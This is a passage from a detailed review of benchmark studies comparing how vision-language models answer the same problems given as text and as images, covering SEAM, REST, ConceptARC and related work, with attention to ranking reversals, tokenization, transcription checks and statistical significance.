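Tang and colleagues looked for problems in how models take in each format. For text, they examined tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens. In SMILES, a lowercase c is a carbon atom in a ring, but a tokenizer may merge several c's into one token, such as "ccc". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B counted 7 carbon atoms in a molecule whose SMILES string was tokenized this way. It correctly counted 11 from the diagram.

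To test the idea, the researchers reran the chess questions on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, splitting the FEN strings so that each piece had its own token. The score was 54.0%, compared with 54.2% before. They suggest that the better split helped, but that the gain was cancelled out because the model had been trained on the old tokens. Correcting the tokens after training therefore didn't help, but poor tokens may still have done harm during training.

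The evidence from the four subjects is suggestive at best. Tokenization problems were worst in chess and chemistry, where models often did about as well with drawings as with text. They were rare in graphs, whose matrices contain only zeros, ones and commas, and text had its largest advantage there. But chess and graphs differ in many other ways.

For images, the researchers point to the way an encoder cuts a picture into patches. They found that models often added links that weren't in the drawing when a patch boundary fell near where lines crossed. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 12B added three such links and then counted four paths between two points instead of two. The researchers illustrate the problem with examples but do not measure how much of the format gap it causes.

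*Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) is a more controlled test of how models read graph drawings. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had to list every link in drawings of grids. It missed 38 of 1,384 horizontal links but only 6 of 1,393 vertical ones. When Liu rotated the pictures 90 degrees, the errors moved to the links that were now horizontal. The graph was the same, so the direction of the line on the page must have caused the difference.

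Besides misreading an image, a model may fail to combine reading and solving, even when it can do each separately. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, asked five models to read values from a chart, to solve the problem from the correct values, and to answer directly from the chart. In 40% to 76% of the wrong direct answers, the model had succeeded at both separate steps. But those models answered without writing out any reasoning. SEAM's prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in every format, so this kind of failure probably matters less there.

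Training may matter more than either format's inherent difficulty. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL chose worse chess moves than random legal play, whether it read boards or FEN. After training on the same million puzzles, a text model reading FEN and a vision-language model reading boards reached similar accuracy and failed in similar ways.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether superficial features of the images affected the scores. Changing the resolution of chess boards moved scores by at most 1.6 points, removing the boards' colour by at most 3.1, and turning molecules upside down by at most 1.9. These effects are small, but the test covered only Qwen2.5-VL models and did not include graph drawings, where the largest reversal occurred.

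### Limits of the comparison

Most of SEAM's images are 400 by 400 pixels, and the sheet music is 600 by 600. Some of the music is 48 measures long, so the notes are small, which may partly explain low scores. *When Vision Meets Graphs* (2026), a survey of graph reasoning, warns that a model given a poor drawing may fail at perception before any reasoning begins. Higher resolution might narrow the gaps, perhaps more for some models than for others.

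The two formats also do not always carry the same information. A FEN string records whether each side may still castle and whether an en passant pawn capture is available, which a picture of the board does not always show. Tang and colleagues say this affects very few questions.

The models worked without tools, although a short program can solve most of the graph questions exactly once it has the matrix. In Liu's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 63% of counting questions correctly from drawings when it reasoned in words. When it wrote a program, it got 93% from drawings and 96% from text. SEAM's results therefore show what models can do by reasoning alone, which is often less than they can do in practice.

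### Whether newer models still change places

Tang and colleagues' leaderboard lists the same 21 models, none of them from 2026. Evidence on newer models has to come from other tests, most of which use different kinds of image.

*TokenSwap* has the widest comparison, with 42 models including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. For its 16 proprietary models, τ between text and image scores is about 0.77, compared with 0.56 for the ten in SEAM. Among the five best at text, τ is 0.4, but their text scores are all between 97.2% and 98.4%. With 1,516 questions, two models at that level must differ by about 1 point before the difference exceeds chance. Three pairs among the five change order between text and images, but in none of them does the difference exceed chance in both formats.

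Three swaps elsewhere among the 16 models do pass, all involving Gemini 3 Flash. It scored 92.5% in text, behind Claude Haiku 4.5 at 95.1%, but led with images, 88.4% to 83.3%. It also changed places with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These reversals depend on Gemini 3 Flash's unusually low text score, which rose to 98.3% when the researchers rebuilt the test using a different model to filter the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 hardly changed. The three reversals may therefore result from how the researchers selected the original questions.

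Scores near the ceiling make reversals hard to detect, because models can't differ by much in the easier format. Harder questions can reveal a larger gap between formats. *Seeing Isn't Enough* tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash on text and on computer-made images of the same text. Switching from text to images lowered their scores by an average of 2.5 points on a mathematics test where all three scored above 95% in text, and by 7.5 points on graduate-level science questions where they scored 74% to 82% in text. The three models ranked in the same order in both formats on each test, but with three models there are only three pairs to check for a reversal.

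Some models now have little trouble reading small graph drawings, the format that produced SEAM's largest reversal. Most of the Gemini models in Liu's study read grids of up to 36 points accurately. On these grids, replacing the image with a text list of links changed accuracy by at most a few percentage points for every model tested through Google's service. The gap was much larger on grids of 49 to 100 points, where Gemini 3.8 Flash, using code, solved 57 of 60 problems from an exact list of links and 6 of 60 from the picture. Google developed all the models that Liu tested through that service, so the results can't establish whether the ranking of companies reverses on large drawings.

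Other developers' models still have large gaps on much smaller graphs, and on IsoBench's maximum-flow drawings GPT-5.6 Terra scored below a small Qwen model under one of two prompts. Reversals can therefore still occur in 2026 models, but the evidence is weaker than SEAM's evidence for 2025 models. Most changes in the leading models' order on tests where they score almost perfectly could be due to chance. The gaps on harder drawings are large enough to reverse a ranking, but showing convincingly whether they do would require testing several developers' leading models on the same large drawings and their text versions.

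## REST: the same words as text and as an image

SEAM's drawings require a model to work out links, notes or chess pieces from a layout. An image of printed words only has to be read, and a model that reads it correctly has the same information it would get from the text. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model also answers as well. The study gave 15 models the same questions as text and as images, and checked whether each model could copy out the words in the image. None of the 15 answered consistently across the two formats, and some pairs of models ranked in the opposite order when the format changed.

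### The questions and the transcription check

The REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests) benchmark has four sets of questions. Three are established: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems). The fourth is a new set of 150 equation puzzles, which no model could have seen in training. Each puzzle gives clues such as 2A + B = 15 and asks for the value of an expression such as 3B − A + 2C.

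REST presents each question as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. For multiple-choice questions, the mixture shows the question as an image and the options as text. For the arithmetic and the puzzles, it shows the facts as an image and the final question as text. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in every format, and the researchers switched extended reasoning off or set it to its minimum.

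The images were easy to read, with black letters on white at 200 dots per inch. The researchers left out questions longer than 800 characters or containing LaTeX. In a separate prompt, each model had to transcribe the image, and the main results count only the questions whose letters and digits it reproduced exactly. Ten of the 15 models did this for more than 95% of questions.

A harder version, REST+, takes 1,085 of the MMLU questions and renders each in ten ways: three fonts at three resolutions, plus one image with coloured text.

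### Three measures of consistency

The Render-Equivalence Rate (RER) is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in all three formats, right or wrong. Max Modal Coverage (MMC) is the share it gets right in at least one format. The Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) is the share of the questions counted in MMC that the model gets wrong in some other format. Five invented questions show how they differ.

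| Correct answer | Text | Mixture | Image | Same answer? | Right in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Yes | All |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | No | Two |
| 30 | 25 | 28 | 30 | No | One |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Yes | None |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | Yes | All |

The model gives the same answer in every format to three of the five questions, so RER is 60%. It gets four right in at least one format, so MMC is 80%. It gets two of those four wrong in another format, so CFR is 50%. Its accuracy is still 60% in every format.

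Averaged over the four sets, RER ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5 mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 90.3%. As with SEAM's agreement rate, much of that range reflects accuracy. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny got less than 1% of the arithmetic images right, and wrong answers to open questions rarely match. GPT-5 mini had an RER of 91.9% on the arithmetic, where its accuracies in the three formats were 95.1%, 93.7% and 94.1%. With those accuracies, it would have been right in all three formats on about 84% of questions even if its results in each format were independent.

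Microsoft's Phi-4 shows most clearly how much can depend on format. On the arithmetic, it solved 85.9% of the questions in at least one format and only 36.7% in all three. The measures are linked by

share right in all formats = MMC × (1 − CFR)

and Phi-4's CFR of 57.3% gives 85.9 × 0.427, or 36.7%. Van Sprang and colleagues describe the difference as untapped potential.

That potential is hard to use. Phi-4's best-format score was 76.5%, from text. Reaching 85.9% would require choosing the right format for each question, which a tester can do only by knowing the answers. Three attempts also give a better chance of a correct answer than one, whatever the format. A model that guessed on four-option questions would get at least one of three attempts right 58% of the time, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's coverage on MMLU was 68.7% although its accuracy never exceeded 30%. The arithmetic questions are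 open-ended, so guessing can't explain Phi-4's coverage. But REST doesn't test models on three wordings of the same text, so some of the extra 9.4 points might have come from rewording alone.

### Which models change places

GPT-4o mini beat the open model InternVL3-14B on MMLU when the questions were given as text, but lost to it when they were given as images. The main results count only the questions each model transcribed correctly, which were 97.5% of the questions for GPT-4o mini and 90.6% for InternVL3-14B, so the two models were scored on slightly different sets. The paper's appendix also gives both models' scores on all the questions.

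| Questions counted | GPT-4o mini, text | InternVL3-14B, text | GPT-4o mini, image | InternVL3-14B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed correctly | 84.4 | 82.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
| All | 84.2 | 82.4 | 76.7 | 82.5 |

REST+ uses a 10% sample of these questions, so the full set should have roughly 10,850. At that size, the interval for GPT-4o mini's 1.8-point lead in text runs from about 0.8 to 2.8 points, and the interval for InternVL3-14B's 5.8-point lead on images runs from about 4.7 to 6.9. The reversal is very likely real, and the interval for the text lead would still exclude zero with a third as many questions. The order also changes on ARC and the arithmetic, but GPT-4o mini's text leads there are below 1 point.

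For all 15 models, Kendall's tau between the text and image rankings on MMLU is 0.81, and ten of the 105 model pairs change order. Four of those ten pairs pass the unpaired test in both formats. One of the four reversals, between Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3-2B, disappears when only correctly transcribed questions are counted, and Gemma then leads in both formats.

Gemma's poor reading probably did not cause that reversal. Gemma transcribed 73.4% of the questions exactly and scored 68.0% on them in text, compared with 64.0% on all questions. It must therefore have scored about 53% in text on the questions it failed to transcribe. Those questions were harder for it even without an image, so the filter gave Gemma an easier test. Its format gap was about 10 points on both groups. The scores on all questions are the fairer comparison for ranking models.

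The equation puzzles have an apparent reversal that fails the test.

| Format | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4o mini | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 75.2% | 65.3% | +9.9 | −1 to +21 |
| Image | 57.4% | 62.0% | −4.6 | −16 to +7 |

GPT-4o mini transcribed all 150 puzzles, and Gemma transcribed 129 (86%). The intervals for the text lead and the image lead both include zero. A paired test might confirm the text lead, but the image lead is about six puzzles, and the unpaired test would need nearly 900 puzzles to confirm a difference of that size.

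Resolution alone can also reverse a ranking. In REST+, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-4o mini by 83.8% to 76.1% at 200 DPI but lost by 73.4% to 77.6% at 50 DPI. Both leads pass the unpaired test, even when the three font versions of each question are counted as one. Here the cause is clearly reading, because the questions were the same and the share that Claude transcribed exactly fell from 94.3% to 57.4%, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 96.9% to 93.5%.

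### Misreading or missing reasoning

Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that misreading is not the main cause of inconsistency at normal resolution. Leaving out the questions a model failed to transcribe barely changed the results. Phi-4's RER rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, and Gemma 3 4B's from 52.3% to 53.9%. Gaps between text and image scores also remained on the puzzles, which use only digits, a few letters and simple signs. Qwen2.5-VL-32B transcribed 99.3% of them but scored 87.2% on text and 75.2% on images.

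Results on the same puzzles weaken the paper's stronger claim that models inherently do better with text. Six of the 15 models scored higher on the images, including InternVL3-2B, which scored 33.3% on images and 14.0% on text. The transcription check shows only that a model can read an image when asked to copy it. The model answered the question in a separate run and may have read the image less carefully then.

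Sun and colleagues found that most models write much shorter answers to images, and they blame skipped reasoning for the errors on images. In one example, a hiker has covered the first 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours, and the model must work out how fast the hiker has to walk the rest to average 4 miles an hour overall. Given the text, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that one hour remained for the last 6 miles and correctly answered 6. Given the image, it wrote only a final answer, 12. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 617 characters for text and 32 for images.

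Unlike REST's prompts, theirs told models to put only the final answer between two tags and did not ask for steps. In a later check on GSM8K, the team used the text in the image to ask models to think step by step as well.

| Model | Text | Image | Image with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 87.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 70.6% |

Under the original prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B leads the other model by 15.6 points in text but trails it by 11.8 on images. Chance does not explain either gap. When the image includes one more sentence, Qwen3-VL-8B leads there too, by 16.4 points. An evaluator using the original prompt would have ranked the two models by how readily they show their working.

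This explains much of the difference between the two studies. REST asked for steps in every format, and the median loss from text to image on its arithmetic questions was only 2.4 points. Skipped reasoning can account for the very large losses that Sun and colleagues found, but it is a less convincing explanation for the large losses some models had in REST. Phi-4 lost 22.0 points on the arithmetic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 28.9. REST marked answers in the wrong form as incorrect and capped most answers at 1,024 tokens, so formatting or truncation may have caused some of those losses.

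Sun and colleagues also classified 5,245 wrong answers. GPT-5.2 proposed the categories, and people reviewed every change and made the final groups. Calculation errors rose from 11.1% of errors in text to 16.7% on images, and formatting errors from 5.9% to 8.0%, while the shares for faulty knowledge and faulty logic barely changed. The team infers that images leave knowledge and logic intact. But these are shares of errors, so a model that makes twice as many errors with the same share of faulty logic has made twice as many logical mistakes. The answer lengths and the effect of the extra sentence are better evidence on this question.

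Having the model answer from its own transcript of the image separates the causes more directly. *Seeing Isn't Enough* attributes the drop from the original text to the transcript to reading, and calls any further drop from the transcript to the image a "reasoning-access gap". In the results of Sun and colleagues, this split varies by task. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.8% from its own transcripts, so reading caused no loss. On MMLU, it scored 78.4% from text, 73.6% from transcripts and 71.0% from images, so reading caused about two-thirds of the loss.

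But transcribing can also introduce errors. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the GSM8K problems directly from images but only 68.2% from its own transcripts of them. In REST, telling models to transcribe before solving helped some and hurt others.

A training experiment provides further evidence that the image often reaches the language model in usable form. When Sun and colleagues trained only the language-model part of Qwen3-VL-8B and left its image encoder unchanged, the model's score on GSM8K problems shown as images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. The encoder must already have been passing on enough information to solve most of those problems.

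Van Sprang and colleagues looked for a cause inside the open models. They compared the list of numbers a model computes for a word with the lists it computes for a picture of what the word names and for an image of the written word. Models whose lists for the same word were more alike tended to be more consistent on REST. The researchers leave open whether the similarity causes the consistency, and better training could well produce both.

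The smaller losses of reasoning models in *TokenSwap* also suggest that reasoning is a large part of the problem, though those models tend to be newer and stronger too. On competition-style mathematics, *VisTIRA* (2026) found gaps of only 2.2 and 1.1 points for two Qwen3-VL models smaller than the one that lost 63 points on GSM8K. Qwen3-VL can evidently solve problems from images under some conditions. GPT-5 lost 6.0 points in the same study, on a larger set of problems.

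### Why font mattered in only one of the studies

REST+ found almost no effect of font. Most models' accuracy varied by less than 2 points across DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font, and the largest difference was 5.3 points, for Phi-3.5. Sun and colleagues, however, found that changing the style of the text could change accuracy by up to 38 points. They suggest that the studies disagree because REST measured consistency and they measured accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, since REST+ also reports accuracy for each font.

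The two studies used different fonts. Sun and colleagues compared their default with inverted colours, a monospaced font and an imitation of handwriting, and only the handwriting lowered accuracy on average. REST+ used no font as unusual as that. But the monospaced font also made a significant difference in 11 of 20 comparisons, so handwriting doesn't account for all of the disagreement.

REST's transcription filter, which keeps only the questions a model transcribed correctly, hides some of the effect of font. On all questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.7% with DejaVu Sans and 76.3% with Courier New. On the questions it transcribed correctly, the scores were 84.3% and 83.2%, so font affected Claude's accuracy mostly by changing how well it read the questions.

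Misreading does not seem to explain the handwriting result, though. When Sun and colleagues had two models transcribe samples of the handwritten questions, the models got only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words wrong. InternVL3-8B misread about 2% of the words in 50 ARC questions but answered only 68% of those questions correctly, compared with 90.3% for the full set in the default font. Questions with more misread words were not significantly more likely to get wrong answers, although 50 questions may be too few to detect a modest effect, and one misread number can make a calculation wrong.

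The prompts may explain the remaining difference. If an unfamiliar font makes a model more likely to skip its reasoning, the font would have a large effect under prompts that don't ask for steps and a small one under REST's, which do. Neither study varied the font and the prompt together, so this is a guess.

REST+'s finding about colour is weaker than it looks. Every model did better with at least one of six colours than with black, but each colour appeared on only about 180 questions, and the best of six small samples will usually beat the average by luck. Most models did better with red or yellow, but each colour appeared on a different sixth of the questions, so the questions shown in red and yellow may have been easier.

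Images of whole documents can reverse the usual advantage of text. On QASPER, which asks questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 55.4% from the plain text, 71.6% from the same text rendered as images, and 75.2% from images of the original pages. Sun and colleagues attribute such gains to the many PDFs in training data, but the familiar look of the pages explains only a small part of GPT-5.2's gain, because most of it appeared with the rendered plain text.

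### Problems as text, as an image and as both

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, ask whether these models reason from images or rely mainly on their language model's skills. Their benchmark, CrossMath, presents each problem as text alone, as an image alone and as both together. Human annotators verified that the versions contain the same information needed for the answer.

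Comparing text with images can't settle that question alone. A model could do worse on images because it reasons only in words and describes the images badly, or because it reasons visually but perceives them poorly. The annotators' check shows that the information is in the image, but not that a model can extract it. REST's transcription check tests whether a model can extract it, but only for words.

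The combined version is more informative than REST's mixture because it includes the full text. If a model scores lower on it than on text alone, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on SEAM's graphs, the image reduced its accuracy, since no information was missing. A model that scores higher with both, as GPT-5 did, has gained something from the image, even if only a clue to how to read the text. REST's mixture can't support either conclusion because it splits the question between the two formats, so a model that ignores the image is missing part of the problem.

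## ConceptARC: grid puzzles as numbers and as pictures

In a ConceptARC puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested these puzzles on three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of them as text and 5.6% as images. People, who saw only images, solved 73.0%. The researchers also graded the rule each model stated, and concluded that accuracy overstates the models' ability in text and understates it on images.

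### The puzzles and their two formats

ConceptARC's puzzles follow the design of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 as a test of general reasoning. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The set is easier than ARC and covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks.

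In the text version, each colour is a digit from 0 to 9, with 0 for black. An invented demonstration might look like this:

```
2 2 0        0 0 0
0 0 0        0 0 0
3 3 3   →    3 3 3
0 0 0        0 0 0
4 4 0        0 0 0
```

The top and bottom shapes disappear and the middle one stays. The image version shows the same grids as coloured squares. In both versions the model has to write its answer as digits and get every cell right, so guessing scores close to zero.

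The two versions do not match perfectly because the answer is always in digits. A model that receives text can copy digits it has already read, while a model that receives an image must also convert each colour to its number. Beger and colleagues found wrong conversions among the errors. Their image prompt also allowed models to "describe the final grid through natural language", but the graders counted verbal descriptions as wrong. People built their answers in an on-screen editor and didn't have to write digits.

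### How the scores compare

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on one attempt, with and without permission to write and run Python code.

| Solver | Text | Image | Text, with Python | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| People | – | 73.0 | – | – |

o3's place relative to people depends on its format. It is 4.1 points ahead of them with text and 67.4 points behind with images. This is not a rank reversal in the strict sense, because nobody gave people the digits. The text comparison sets o3 in its better format against people in what is presumably theirs.

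Even on those terms, o3 and people are close to level. If both scores came from 480 answers, the interval for o3's lead would run from about −1 to 10 points. People gave thousands of answers, which narrows the interval, but three tasks share each set of demonstrations, which widens it. The gap also varies widely by concept. With text and Python, o3 solved 80% of the counting tasks and people solved 61%, but on tasks that involve cleaning up a noisy grid, o3 solved 46.7% and people solved 89%. The answer to a counting task is often a single short row, whereas cleaning up means reproducing most of a large grid.

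Claude and Gemini also change order, but that reversal is not established. Claude leads by five tasks on images, 25 to 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini leads by 5.8 points in text, with an interval from just below 0 to about 12, and that lead depends on how strictly the graders treated layout. On 59 text tasks, Claude gave the right grid in the wrong layout, such as with brackets around the rows or slashes between them. When Beger and colleagues accepted other layouts, Claude's score rose to 72.5% and Gemini's stayed at 66.0%, which put Claude ahead in both formats.

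Without Python, the three models' image scores were too low to show any difference between them. Python raised o3's score by 23.6 points and the other two by less than 2. Models often misjudged the size of a grid in an image, and with Python they could use computer-vision software to measure it. An evaluator who tested only images and allowed no tools would have missed o3's 22-point lead over each of the other models when all three could use Python.

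### Grading the rule as well as the answer

Psychologists distinguish performance on a test from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A pupil can pass by memorising answers, or fail because of bad handwriting. Beger and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking each model to state its rule along with its grid. They classed a rule as intended if it captured the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fit the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them.

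In one puzzle, which works like the invented grids above, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Claude, working from text, stated that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, settle ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits every demonstration, so the graders called it unintended rather than incorrect, even though it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule was to remove every object of the smallest size, which did not fit all the demonstrations.

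A few demonstrations usually fit more than one rule. The invented grids fit all three rules because the top and bottom shapes have two cells each and the middle one has three. If another demonstration had a top shape of one cell, o3's rule would fail because it would leave the bottom shape in place, but Gemini's would still work.

The next table covers runs with Python allowed. It compares each model's accuracy with the share of all tasks on which the model stated the intended rule. For text, the rule shares combine the paper's separate breakdowns for correct and incorrect grids.

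| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Image: correct grid | Image: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

On images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. In text, this was only true of Claude, and only slightly, while o3 and Gemini produced the right grid more often than they stated the intended rule. o3's 20-point lead over Claude in text disappears when the models are scored on the rule instead of the grid.

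The reversal is clearer in the rules than in the grids. Claude led Gemini by 11.5 points in text (interval about 5 to 18), and Gemini led Claude by 9.1 points on images (interval about 4 to 14). Both intervals would still exclude zero, but only just, if the three tasks from each puzzle counted as one. Ranking by accuracy gives the opposite order, with Gemini ahead in text and Claude ahead on images. The rule scores depend on human judgement, though, and in a check on 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed on 84.8%.

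The claim that accuracy overstates ability in text rests mainly on correct grids that came with an unintended or incorrect rule. These made up about 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct grids, 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. The figure for people rises to 9% if grids with rules that were missing or too unclear to grade are excluded.

How serious this is depends on whether an unintended rule counts as a failure. Beger and colleagues do not call such rules wrong. On about 86% of the text tasks, o3 stated a rule that fitted the demonstrations, intended or not, which is higher than its accuracy. The results support the narrower claim that o3 finds the rule a person would choose less often than its accuracy suggests. This would matter in a new puzzle where that rule and the unintended one give different answers.

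### Does a stated rule show how the model solved the task?

Judging a model's competence by the rule it states assumes that the model used that rule. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid that came with it, and found that it did in 92% to 98% of the cases they could judge. The rules were therefore probably related to the answers.

However, the check can't distinguish an intended rule from a shortcut when both lead to the same grid, and those are the cases in dispute. The stated rule is also part of the final answer, not a record of the reasoning before it, so a model could find the grid one way and then write a tidier rule that fits it. The rules also varied between attempts. Each model tried 48 tasks three times, and its rule fell into the same group all three times on only 54% to 56% of the tasks the team could compare, although the overall percentages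 were stable. The shares in the table therefore describe a model's general tendency better than its method on any one puzzle.

A more direct test is to change the input and see whether the score changes. In a small experiment on ARC's own puzzles, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as & and @, which carry the same information but have no numerical order. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% on one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% on another. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits, perhaps through training on ARC puzzles, and may use numerical shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that grids of symbols are unusual text, which a model may read less well. Swapping the digits between colours would help separate these explanations, because it would change the colours' numerical order while keeping the characters familiar.

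Other evidence shows that a model can state the right rule and still fail to use it. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five newer models on 400 ARC puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether other pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output grid. When a model had written a correct program but got one of the other tasks wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the model's program only 21.1% of the time. A low figure is almost guaranteed, because a wrong answer has to disagree with a correct program. Still, it means most of these errors did not come from consistently applying one mistaken rule.

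*PotARCin* also reports a rank reversal that does not involve images. MiniMax M2.5 solved 72.9% of the puzzles in the ordinary way and Kimi K2.5 solved 63.4%, but Kimi passed all five extra tests on 38.6% of puzzles and MiniMax on 20.6%. Both gaps are larger than chance would explain. The extra tests are different questions about the same rule, not matched versions of one question, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the kind of answer requested.

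*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) is a follow-up to ConceptARC that tests understanding without relying on stated rules. It gave open models 1,600 newly generated puzzles as text, each with ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

A model that knows every rule can still fail to solve all ten grids through slips, since every cell has to be right. With a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid, it would solve all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Low consistency is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a model lacks understanding.

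Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations after it read the demonstrations. Puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar representations than puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's concepts. This suggests that the model forms abstractions, though not quite the ones the designers used to sort the puzzles. It does not show that the model uses them to find its answers. The study did not test images, so it does not update the measured gaps between formats.

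The other half of the 2025 conclusion, that image accuracy understates ability, has better support. The team found signs of misperception, such as wrong grid sizes and slightly misplaced objects, in 49% of o3's image tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. A model can describe the right rule from a rough reading of the picture, but it needs an exact reading to produce the grid. The low scores understate how well the models find rules, but they are still a fair measure of how often the models can complete the whole task from an image.

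### Why coloured squares are hard to read

Most models in the REST study could copy printed words from an image almost perfectly, so ConceptARC's very low image scores must have a more specific cause than difficulty with images in general. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) compared two kinds of image. It used 15 grids of 15 by 15 cells and showed each grid in two images, one with dots and # signs for empty and filled cells and the other with white and black squares. Three models had to transcribe the images without using code.

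Levental's main measure is F1, which combines precision P, the share of cells marked as filled that really are filled, with recall R, the share of filled cells that the model found:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

| Model | F1, characters | F1, squares | Cells right, characters | Cells right, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 | 91.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 90.6 | 66.9 |
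| Gemini 3 | 62.8 | 28.7 | 83.9 | 73.3 |

All three models did far worse with squares, although both versions were images. Levental suggests that the models locate printed characters by recognising them as text, and locate plain shapes much less precisely. When he wrote a 0 or 1 inside each square in a smaller test on three grids, F1 rose to about 80% for Claude and 86% for Gemini, but only to 51% for ChatGPT. ConceptARC's images are the harder kind, because their cells contain no characters.

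Whether the ranking changes depends on the measure. The three models keep the same order by F1 (Kendall's tau = 1), but the order is fully reversed by the share of cells right (tau = −1). The reversal is misleading because only about 27% of the cells were filled, so a model that marked every cell as empty would get about 73% right, almost exactly Gemini's score. Gemini came first because it marked few cells as filled, and it found only 20% of the filled cells.

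Some newer models can read grids well from images. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) asked models to find the shortest path through each of 100 drawn mazes without tools. GPT-5.5 solved 96% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31%. Given the correct grid as text, Claude solved 90%, so most of its errors came from reading the picture. Even the successful models usually turned the image into a text grid and then searched it step by step.

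*Lost in the Grid* (2026) used a different set of mazes and reports that every proprietary model tested solved at least 82% of them in a single attempt, whether they were given as text or as images. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 84.4% with text and 46.7% with images when it was shown the board after each move.

### When images work better than text

Text is not always the better format for a grid. In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models interactive puzzles that take several moves to solve. For four of the puzzles, they replaced the images with ASCII drawings (pictures made of keyboard characters). GPT-5's success rate rose on most of the four, often to three or four times its level with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one, got worse on another, and did not change significantly on the other two. Two open models struggled in both formats.

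On the fourth puzzle, which involves moving a matchstick to correct an equation, every model did much better with the image than with the ASCII version. The ASCII version was itself a poor picture, made of text. It drew each digit as a large shape using many irregularly spaced characters, so a model had to assemble a 7 from scattered marks and could not simply recognise it.

Models can also struggle with plain numbers when the task depends on their layout. In *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, Lo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to transpose a matrix, or turn its rows into columns. With text input, the share of matrices transposed perfectly fell from 92.7% at 12 by 12 to 0.8% at 20 by 20. With images, it was still 90.8% at 20 by 20. The numbers in a column are stacked vertically in an image but far apart in text, so a model reading text has to count positions to find them.

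These figures compare two models that could differ in more than format. The text results come from GLM-4-9B and the image results from Glyph, a related model with an image encoder, and Lo and colleagues trained each for the task. A further test suggests that the image model's advantage came from seeing the numbers in rows and columns. When it was given a picture of the matrix as running text, with brackets and commas, it did worse than the text model. Both models are small, and a leading model that can run code would not need to transpose a matrix by reading it.

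Large models can also do better with pictures than with symbols without special training. In *The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026), two versions of Claude were about 90% accurate at judging whether two knot drawings had the same symbolic code, but did no better than chance when given the codes themselves.

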